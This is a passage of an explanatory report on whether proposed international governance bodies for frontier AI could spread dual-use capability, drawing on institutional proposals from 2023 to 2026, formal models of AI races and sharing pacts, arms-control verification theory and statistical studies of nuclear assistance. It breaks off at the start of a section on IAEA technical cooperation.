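# Whether international governance bodies for frontier AI could spread dual-use capability

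## The proposed international bodies and what each could spread

International governance bodies for frontier AI are organisations through which states, often together with companies and researchers, would assess, regulate, share or jointly build the most capable AI systems. Most have only been proposed. The proposals range from a panel of scientists who write reports to a laboratory that would train its own models. Their supporters share the premise that no single state or company can manage the risks alone, because AI systems and the harm people could do with them cross borders.

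Some of these bodies would work by widening access to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describes the dilemma this creates. Among other options, it considers an organisation that would either bring the benefits of advanced AI to countries that lack them or put control of the technology in the hands of a broad coalition. Either way, the organisation would have to share a good deal. The paper says this may be hard to do without diffusing dangerous technology around the world if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to proliferate.

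A model that could only forecast rainfall would be of little use to an attacker, and one that nobody could copy would stay with its owner. Ho and colleagues doubted that frontier systems are so easy to contain, because developers may struggle to stop others from imitating a widely deployed model and to guard every point at which a thief might copy it. An international body that wanted to repair security holes in power grids, for example, or to catch other people's misuse of AI, would also need very capable general-purpose systems, the kind whose misuse would do the most damage.

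### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest large models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. This is a difficulty for any body whose authority covers only frontier models.

A dual-use capability is one that can be used both for peaceful purposes and to cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in computer code, for example, helps both engineers who fix them and intruders who exploit them. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it, and it can happen through diversion or leakage. Diversion occurs when materials, knowledge or access supplied for a permitted purpose are used for a forbidden one. For example, a university might receive a biology model for vaccine research,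 and an army laboratory might use the same account to design a pathogen. Leakage occurs when shared technology reaches parties outside the arrangement, as when a thief copies the university's model and sells it.

How much a recipient can do depends on the form in which it receives the technology. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model. A departing employee could carry them out on a disk, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. With hosted access, people use a model that stays on its owner's computers, as when someone types a question into a chatbot's website. The owner can log that use, limit it and cut it off. But users can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Ho and colleagues cited Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers built in 2023,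 as an example of this.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and contact with experts, and that written instructions do not convey. An engineer who has managed several large training runs may notice early that a new one is going wrong, but would find it hard to write down how they could tell. People take this knowledge with them when they leave, so an owner cannot revoke it.

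### Four institutional models

Ho and colleagues started with the functions international bodies could perform, including research, development and the diffusion of technology, as well as setting and enforcing rules. They then grouped these functions into four idealised institutions, but allowed that existing organisations could take on the work and that one organisation could combine several roles. The table arranges the institutions by what their members would pool. The Frontier AI Collaborative appears twice because it could distribute models that companies have already built or develop its own, and these two approaches would expose different things.

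| Body | What members would pool | Precedents | What could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Test results; published accounts of what dangerous models can do |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards and inspection | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency | Test results; inspectors' knowledge of training methods; chips or model access, where these are a reward for joining |
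| Frontier AI Collaborative, as distributor | Access to models | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear fuel bank | Outputs, and through them distilled copies; weights, if a thief reaches them; skilled people; computing infrastructure |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, as developer | Joint development | Atomic Development Authority, a proposal made after the Second World War | Weights; source code; training methods; skilled people; chips |
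| AI Safety Project | Joint safety research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project | Weights; model designs and training methods; outputs; skilled people |

Ho and colleagues named the main routes by which technology could escape from the Collaborative and the Safety Project, but none for the Commission. They worried instead that governments would politicise the Commission's work and that the science of AI risk was still thin. The Commission's experts would assess dual-use capabilities, among other topics. A frank public account of what a model can do might alert someone who had not thought of it, but that risk is small compared with the loss of a model.

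The Governance Organization is harder to classify because its access to sensitive information would grow with its powers. In the weakest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger version would check that governments adopt and enforce good rules, roughly as international aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies do. In the strongest version, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them. Ho and colleagues expected some states to fear that such inspections would reveal secrets to adversaries. They thought that information security rules could address part of this concern, and that automated monitoring might allow close inspection of a training run without revealing how it works.

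An inspecting body could also spread capability through the incentives it offers states to join. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to AI technology or computing resources could be conditional on participation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a similar bargain, promising its members help with peaceful nuclear technology while inspecting for weapons work. A standards body that adopted this approach would also be sharing AI technology or computing resources.

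The warning about diffusion applies to the Collaborative in particular. Ho and colleagues argue that poorer countries might need it because private developers may neglect their languages and needs, or charge too much. Firms also restrict access to their models, partly to prevent imitation, and this can block socially valuable uses. A Collaborative could fill the gap, but partly by relaxing the restriction that makes distillation difficult. It would also pay for education and infrastructure, without which access does little good. These raise what one might call a country's latent capability, the ability to build a dangerous system quickly if it chooses to. The paper's chart of functions and goals marks distributing access as a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology, but only a "maybe" for safe development and for easing rivalry between states.

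The Safety Project's researchers would need advanced models to study, even though its purpose is to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues list what they could do with that access: copy the weights illegally, clone the model from its outputs, or work out its design and training process well enough for someone to replicate it. The danger varies with the kind of research. People who write tests for dangerous abilities, or who attack a model to find its weak points (red-teaming), can work through hosted access. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive model. Ho and colleagues also propose that the Project publish its safety findings and share commercially valuable inventions with member states, or license them cheaply, to encourage countries to join. Those inventions could well include better ways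 to train models.

### The proposals of 2026

The Commission already has a close counterpart. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and one of its two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2023 paper. In July 2026 the panel presented its first report in Geneva to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 UN members (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue pools models or chips. But the consultations before the meeting showed that many governments hope to get capacity-building from global cooperation. Governments were the only group to rank it first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

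Most of the year's other prominent proposals concern standards and inspection. On 21 September a group of leaders, including the prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland, issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

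Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), while the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission when the Dutch government published the text a day later (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and others could still join. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, so a verification body without those two states would have little computing power to verify. Ho and colleagues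 had foreseen that governments might be tempted to start with a club of like-minded countries, which can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist the rest later.

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on the same day as the leaders' statement. The paper proposes a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier systems, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead.

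France issued a separate declaration on 9 November. Six states signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak.

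Two weeks later, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

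The leaders' statement, OpenAI's plan, the Paris declaration and Guterres's framework all centre on testing, reporting and oversight rather than the transfer of models. They would spread knowledge about testing, and the Paris text is the most specific about this. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. They single out cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as areas of concern. A protocol for checking whether a model will help with a pathogen is also, to some degree, a guide to getting that help, though it is of limited use to someone without a capable model. The declaration limits the published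 findings to non-sensitive ones but does not repeat that limit for the repository, so much would depend on who decides what goes in.

Some proposals would share capability itself, but they have attracted less attention. At the Barbados summit, participants asked governments, businesses and philanthropies to create regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI systems train and run, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A basic level is presumably far too little to train a frontier model but might be enough to run one, so the danger of sharing chips depends on whether a model's weights have leaked from somewhere else.

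China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization may go further. Tanner and colleagues report that Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025 and that 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation in innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation that includes computing, open ecosystems and security governance. In the 2023 paper's terms, the organization looks closer to a Collaborative than to a Governance Organization, but it is not yet clear how much its members would share or whether they would share anything near the frontier.

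### Three answers

People who expect international bodies to spread capability emphasise the supply effect, the degree to which sharing helps a recipient that wants a dangerous capability to get it. Ho and colleagues make this argument when they warn about the Collaborative, though they don't conclude that nobody should build one. Some governments have acted on a related premise. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, which makes sense only if access to these inputs matters. The Netherlands has since signed both the September statement and the Paris declaration, which is consistent with its restrictions because a government can withhold chips from a rival and still want common rules.

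The opposing view is that such bodies would reduce the spread. Among political leaders, Guterres and the signatories of the September statement come closest to this view. They expect common standards and verification to bring the risks under control, but they do not discuss how many states would end up with dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues describe how the bodies might reduce the spread, in a part of their paper they label speculative. A country might accept stricter regulation, or limits on military AI, in return for membership and access to safe technology. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might also make states less alarmed about falling behind, and so make a race less intense. Both claims concern the demand effect, which is how much sharing and the conditions attached to it change the number of recipients that try to get a dangerous capability. They hold only if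 states regard access on someone else's terms as a tolerable substitute for their own programme.

Both answers may change over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many states will soon be able to develop a capability that a body withholds today, so sharing it will do less additional harm. Access will also become a weaker reward. Ho and colleagues think a Collaborative's protective work would be most useful in this situation, when many actors can train dangerous models and defenders need a head start.

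Ho and colleagues give the remaining answer, that the outcome depends on design. In their view, whether a Collaborative could be a legitimate home for powerful AI depends on whether it can pursue technology powerful enough to affect international stability while managing its proliferation. They suggest compartmentalising information, structuring access to models and restricting the movement of weights. They add that the body may need to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have joined a governance regime. These last two measures conflict, because exclusion keeps the technology from the states most likely to divert it, but the body can reduce demand only if an offer of access changes those same states' ambitions.

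## What models of technology sharing predict

A body that shares AI technology can change how many states end up with a dangerous capability. The supply effect changes the share of attempts that succeed. The demand effect changes the share of states that try, and can raise it if what they receive tempts them. Leakage adds holders from outside the arrangement. The expected number of holders is therefore

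number of states × share that try × share of those that succeed + outsiders who gain the capability through leakage.

The numbers below are illustrative. There are 20 states, and sharing raises the success rate of those that try from 40% to 60%. Leakage is zero for now.

| Case | Share that try | Share of those that succeed | Expected holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing body | 30% | 40% | 2.4 |
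| Sharing body, large fall in attempts | 15% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Sharing body, break-even | 20% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Sharing body, small fall in attempts | 22% | 60% | 2.64 |

Because sharing makes success one and a half times as likely, attempts have to fall by a third to keep the number of holders the same. A fall to 22% is substantial but still leaves more holders than there would be without the body. The fall to 15% reduces the average number of holders by only 0.6. That gain disappears if the capability leaks to more than 0.6 outsiders on average, for example because there is a 70% chance that one group steals it.

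Sharing a technology is most dangerous when few states could master it by themselves, because attempts must then fall much further to break even. If 80% of the states that try would succeed without help, sharing can raise this to at most 100%, and a fall in attempts from 30% to 24% offsets the increase. But if only 10% would succeed alone and sharing raises this to 60%, attempts must fall from 30% to 5%.

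The result also depends on which states stop trying. Suppose three of the six states that try are determined and each have a 70% chance of success, while the other three are half-hearted and each have a 10% chance. The expected number of holders is again 2.4. If the body persuades all the half-hearted states to stop but raises the determined states' chances to 90%, the number of attempts halves, but the expected number of holders rises to 2.7.

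Statistical studies have tried to measure the supply effect in nuclear history. Formal models are more useful for studying the demand effect, because they can explain why a state would stop trying to acquire weapons.

### Sharing as a way to stop a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race in which one state gives up because its rival shares technology with it. The title comes from the IAEA's bargain over nuclear technology.

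The model has two states. Each has a stock of AI knowledge that grows in steps, and one state (the leader) starts some steps ahead of the other (the laggard). In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may move it up a step. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals put to harmful use, and a failure harms both states no matter which one caused it. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes with the other.

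Each rung brings a steady benefit. The states split this benefit if both have reached the rung, and the leader keeps all of it if the laggard has not. Transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, is on a higher rung, but neither state knows which one. In every period after one state reaches it, that state gains a prize and the other suffers a loss.

If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they usually race, although a laggard may drop out once it has fallen far enough behind. If they respond to past behaviour, they can also make a pact. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older advance each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, the pact ends and they race.

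No outside authority enforces the pact. The leader keeps to it because doing so guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gives up the prize for being first, but receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research and also suffers fewer accidents.

The pact works only if the leader has reason to fear the laggard and the laggard has reason to doubt that it can win, so the size of the gap matters. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a pact. When they are worth more, each advance justifies the research behind it, and the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. In that case, a leader with a long lead has little reason to share unless the laggard's accidents would be very harmful, and a laggard that is very close would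 rather try to overtake.

In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, the pact holds only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader stops sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes. When they made losing less harmful in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap, because it had too little to lose from a race. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap allows a pact. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which lays out states' incentives without a formal model, also suggests that these incentives may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next.

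Stafford and Trager's model complicates proposals to share AI with the whole world. Like Ho and colleagues, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats AI resources as an incentive to join, but it offers them to states far from the frontier. Those states pose little threat of winning a race, so in the model the leader may have little reason to keep sharing with them. It has the strongest reason to share with its closest rivals, whose use of the technology it presumably fears most.

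### Technology or cash

The leader could pay the laggard not to race instead of sharing technology, but a single payment fails because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments can fail too. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the laggard's threat to resume the race weakens and the leader is willing to pay less over time. Eventually the leader may be able to stop paying without consequences. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point, so the leader will stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, including the first. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap between them constant.

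Stafford and Trager also found some cases in which technology-sharing and cash deals both work, and others in which only cash does. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a different model, in which rivals can end the race by agreeing to share the winner's prize. They do this through windfall clauses, which are commitments to give away part of an exceptional gain. A large enough share removes the reason to deploy a dangerous system first. But the winner would have to honour the clause after winning, when the losers could no longer threaten it. Although a court could compel a company to pay, it is hard to see who could compel a state that had just gained a decisive advantage.

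The argument against cash probably also applies to hosted access, which Stafford and Trager mention as another way to compensate a laggard but do not model. The laggard would enjoy the benefits while falling further behind, until the leader had little to lose by cutting it off. Hosted access may spread less capability than other kinds of sharing, but it would also give the recipient more reason to keep its own programme as insurance.

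### Monitoring

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption in two extensions. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, but making full use of its discoveries would expose it, as would an accident. For some parameter values the laggard still prefers to comply, for instance when transformative AI is far off or when accidents are likely or severe, because it receives the leader's older discoveries anyway.

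In the other extension, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard then cannot demand a rung for each new discovery, so the leader hands over one rung at fixed intervals. This can work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager do not model a case in which neither side can see the other's progress, and they expect that a real agreement would need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

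Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating when two countries agree to pause their AI development. In Gan's illustration, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if the rival catches it in time and restarts its own development. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so this level of monitoring gives little protection against a government that miscalculates or values winning more than its rivals suppose.

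### What the pact assumes

Stafford and Trager's pact depends on the laggard's threat to resume the race, so it has to preserve the laggard's latent capability, and in absolute terms it increases that capability. If the leader climbs ten rungs and the pact then collapses, the laggard resumes the race ten rungs higher than where it started. It is no closer to the leader, but it may now be able to do serious harm to everyone else. The leader might accept this because it has stayed ahead, but a body that wants to limit the number of dangerous states should be much more concerned.

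The pact also works only if safe discoveries can be separated from dangerous ones. In the model this is easy, because the leader shares only rungs it has already passed. None of these can be transformative AI, and the laggard runs no risk of failure when it uses knowledge the leader has tested. General-purpose AI fits this description poorly, because the laggard could divert a model that had caused the leader no trouble. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma governments face in trying to restrain military competition over a technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that even in the nuclear case, which they use to illustrate their model, civilian knowledge makes weapons easier to build.

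The model also leaves out everyone except the two states, including thieves, departing engineers and third countries that start a programme because they have seen the laggard improve. It therefore offers a reason why attempts might fall but has no bearing on leakage.

The temptation to race may also grow while the gap in knowledge stays constant. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, in which knowledge passes to it from the leader. With numbers mostly assumed or taken from a published scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. But computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. After one year the follower could close the same gap in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. A laggard under Stafford and Trager's pact might likewise find racing more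 attractive every year if its stock of chips kept growing.

Gan's model also suggests how leakage to a rival would weaken a pause. In its simplest version, a follower catches a halted leader after ln(1 + dG/a)/d months, where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a sharing body doubled d in the example above, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of 12.

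### Revealing what rivals can do

A body can change a race without transferring any technology, simply by publishing what each side can do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing for a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a given level of capability and decides how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. Its performance, k, is its capability minus its investment in safety. The first state wins with probability

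1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning, and if m is 50, the same lead gives 99%. The winner then uses the technology, and its investment in safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability that it avoids a disaster for both.

Revealing capabilities can lower the risk if the states learn that they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both take less care over safety. In the extreme case, where the smallest lead settles the race, the leader's investment in safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the states (how much each minds losing to the other), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

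Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer on average than secrecy unless the race was very decisive. In their simulation, secrecy became safer when decisiveness (m) reached 6. They expect decisiveness to be low while a field is new and to rise as the remaining steps become clear, so publishing test results could make a race safer early on but more dangerous later.

They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built up its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Reliable information might have prevented the buildup. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close rival and led the US government to speed up its own satellite project. These cases fit the theory,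 but one example for each combination of information and gap is a weak test of it.

The model concerns accidents more than proliferation. Both states always take part in the race, and information changes only how careful they are. They also choose just once, so neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that can respond to each other by speeding up or pausing at any time, where a disaster ends the profits of both. Each company can restrain the other by threatening to race, but if new models stay hidden until deployment, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, restraint may survive only if cheating is discovered soon enough. When the danger is high, restraint can survive however long discovery takes, and when it is low, the companies race even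 if they learn of cheating quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a panel that publishes scores may show two rivals that they are closely matched and leave each to decide how to react. The same scores could support restraint if the rivals had already agreed on limits and knew how each would respond to a breach.

### Inspection that reveals too much

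In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offered one reason why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. Rivals may refuse the monitoring that such limits need. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other can offer it a deal or take costly action, such as building up its own forces or attacking. The first state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections, but an inspector who enters a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

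Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. Suppose inspectors must catch at least 60% of cheating to deter it, but any inspection that catches more than 40% exposes too much. Then no deal is possible. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat, and it would never require perfect monitoring.

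Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in several historical negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement between the great powers in that period covered only large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the problem appears common, but it may not have caused every failure to agree in those periods.

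The conflict is worse when the restricted capability resembles a civilian one, when a state can produce it quickly at many sites, or when it sits beside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they resemble civilian technology, and frontier AI has the same problem. AI developers also have many secrets to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that model weights and algorithms are highly sensitive, and that inspections have historically had to avoid leaks that threaten security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors see less of anything else. Other proposed methods would confirm compliance while revealing very little.

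Coe and Vaynman modelled the risk that inspection teaches a rival how to defeat the inspected state. Inspectors of an AI laboratory might also learn how to build what they are inspecting, and a multinational team could spread that knowledge to several countries. In terms of the example with 20 states, inspection can reduce the number of attempts while increasing both supply and leakage. Gan's calculation, in which a 32% chance of detection is enough, includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes.

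### How far the models can go

These models can rule out sweeping claims, such as that sharing always increases the number of states pursuing a dangerous capability, that more openness is always safer, or that an agreement must catch every violation to work. They cannot show how often the favourable conditions occur.

These models don't predict that states will cooperate, even when conditions are favourable. Wherever Stafford and Trager's pact is possible, an outcome without cooperation, usually a race, is also possible, and the model doesn't show which one states will choose. The same is true of Gan's agreement. An international body might help by giving governments a place to agree on the better outcome, but this argument doesn't come from the models.

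The results can also be very sensitive to numbers nobody has measured. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to a country's survival and control. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep to a pause for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they have no reason to start pausing.

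## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and weapons programmes

Researchers can roughly estimate some of these effects from nuclear history. Since the 1950s, governments and the IAEA have helped many countries with civilian nuclear technology, and a few of those countries later sought weapons. Political scientists have compared countries that received more help with countries that received less. Each observation is usually a country-year, so Brazil in 1975 and Brazil in 1976 count as two observations. For each country-year, they record how much help the country had received, whether it was seeking weapons or had acquired them, and other facts that might explain its choice, such as its wealth and its disputes with neighbours. They then use a regression to estimate how much the chance of a weapons programme differs between countries that received different amounts of help but are alike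 on the other recorded facts. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

Some studies count the countries that start or run a weapons programme, which bears on the demand effect. Others count the countries that end up with a weapon, which mixes supply and demand unless the researcher looks only at countries that were already trying to get one.

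### Agreements between governments

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied agreements in which one government promised another nuclear technology, materials or expertise for peaceful use. The data cover the years from 1950 to 2000 and include more than 2,000 such agreements. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced threats to their security. The pattern held even for help that suppliers tend to consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

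The finding about threats suggests that a smaller threat may be enough to make a government with trained engineers and a working reactor try for weapons, because it can start a programme more cheaply than one that has to begin from nothing. The help may arrive years before the threat, under leaders who have no interest in weapons. In Stafford and Trager's model, the recipient stops competing because it wants to keep receiving the technology. The recipients Fuhrmann studied were also getting technology for peaceful use, but as a group they tried for weapons more often.

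Fuhrmann's companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found that governments used nuclear assistance to strengthen their allies, to befriend the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. A country with a powerful enemy may therefore attract nuclear assistance and want a bomb for the same reason. The regression can correct for this only to the extent that the data measure the threat. Alliances could also bias the estimate in the other direction, because an ally protected by another state's nuclear weapons has less need of its own.

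Agreements are also an imprecise measure of help, because a country can sign one and receive very little. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

### Help with the hardest steps

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied "sensitive" assistance, a much narrower kind of help. A country received it only if another state helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Such plants can produce the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part to obtain. Help with reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve countries met the definition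 between 1945 and 2000, starting with China in 1958.

Kroenig expected this help to matter for several reasons. A proven design saves a country years of work, and buying or receiving equipment can cost less than developing it. A country that gets a plant quickly also gives its opponents less time to stop it. Experts from the supplier can also pass on tacit knowledge. After China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery had argued in 2005 that recipients without such knowledge would still struggle, so the value of a transfer may depend heavily on whether experts come with it.

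Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate a country's risk of acquiring its first nuclear weapon in a given year. The data covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. Sensitive assistance made the risk about eight times as high, an increase of 711%. Industrial capacity made a larger difference. Countries above a threshold of steel and electricity production had about 30 times the risk of those below it.

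Another of Kroenig's models included only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, and found that assistance raised the risk by 338%, to more than four times what it would otherwise have been. Because all 18 countries were already trying, this model comes closest of any in these studies to isolating the supply effect. The gap between 711% and 338% would be expected if help made countries more likely to try as well as more likely to succeed, but the two figures come from different samples and are too uncertain for the comparison to be strong evidence.

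Kroenig then used matching to try to correct for differences between recipients and other countries. This method pairs each observation of a recipient with one of a non-recipient that has similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. The estimate rose to about 13 times the risk. But matching cannot account for unrecorded differences, and a government's determination is hard to record. A determined government may search harder for a supplier, and a supplier may help a country because it wants that country to have the bomb.

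The main weakness is that a finding from almost 6,000 observations depends on three countries. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The standard error in Kroenig's main model implies that the true multiple could plausibly lie anywhere from about two to 28. Removing any one of the three countries leaves the result statistically significant, but removing any two does not. Kroenig considers this unsurprising, since only one positive case would be left.

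The 711% estimate may also be too low in one respect. The model attributes each bomb to the country that built it, so it omits the original supplier's contribution when a recipient goes on to help other countries. Five of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list (Pakistan, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) got some or all of their help from a country that had itself received sensitive assistance. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, after the data end.

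Kroenig also tested whether less sensitive help had the same effect, and the result conflicts with Fuhrmann's. Countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. The estimate was negative in every model and statistically significant in some. Kroenig suggested that the bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

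Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) discussed Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal to which Fuhrmann also contributed. The two sets of statistics may conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, of which a country could have dozens, while Kroenig's check recorded only whether a country had ever had help with a reactor. Two reasonable measures of civilian help can point in opposite directions, which is a reason for caution about either.

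### Help from the IAEA

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied assistance from an international body, which makes their study the most relevant to proposals for sharing AI. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives member states equipment, training and advice. Brown and Kaplow describe it as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance and an important part of the agency's bargain with its members. If the bargain worked as intended, recipients should be no more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons.

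Much of the programme concerns fields such as medicine and farming, which are of little use to a weapons designer. Brown and Kaplow expected only some of the help to lower the cost of a weapons programme, and they separated out projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle. The cycle runs from mining uranium, through enriching it and using it in a reactor, to dealing with the waste. Their data cover the agency's projects since 1972.

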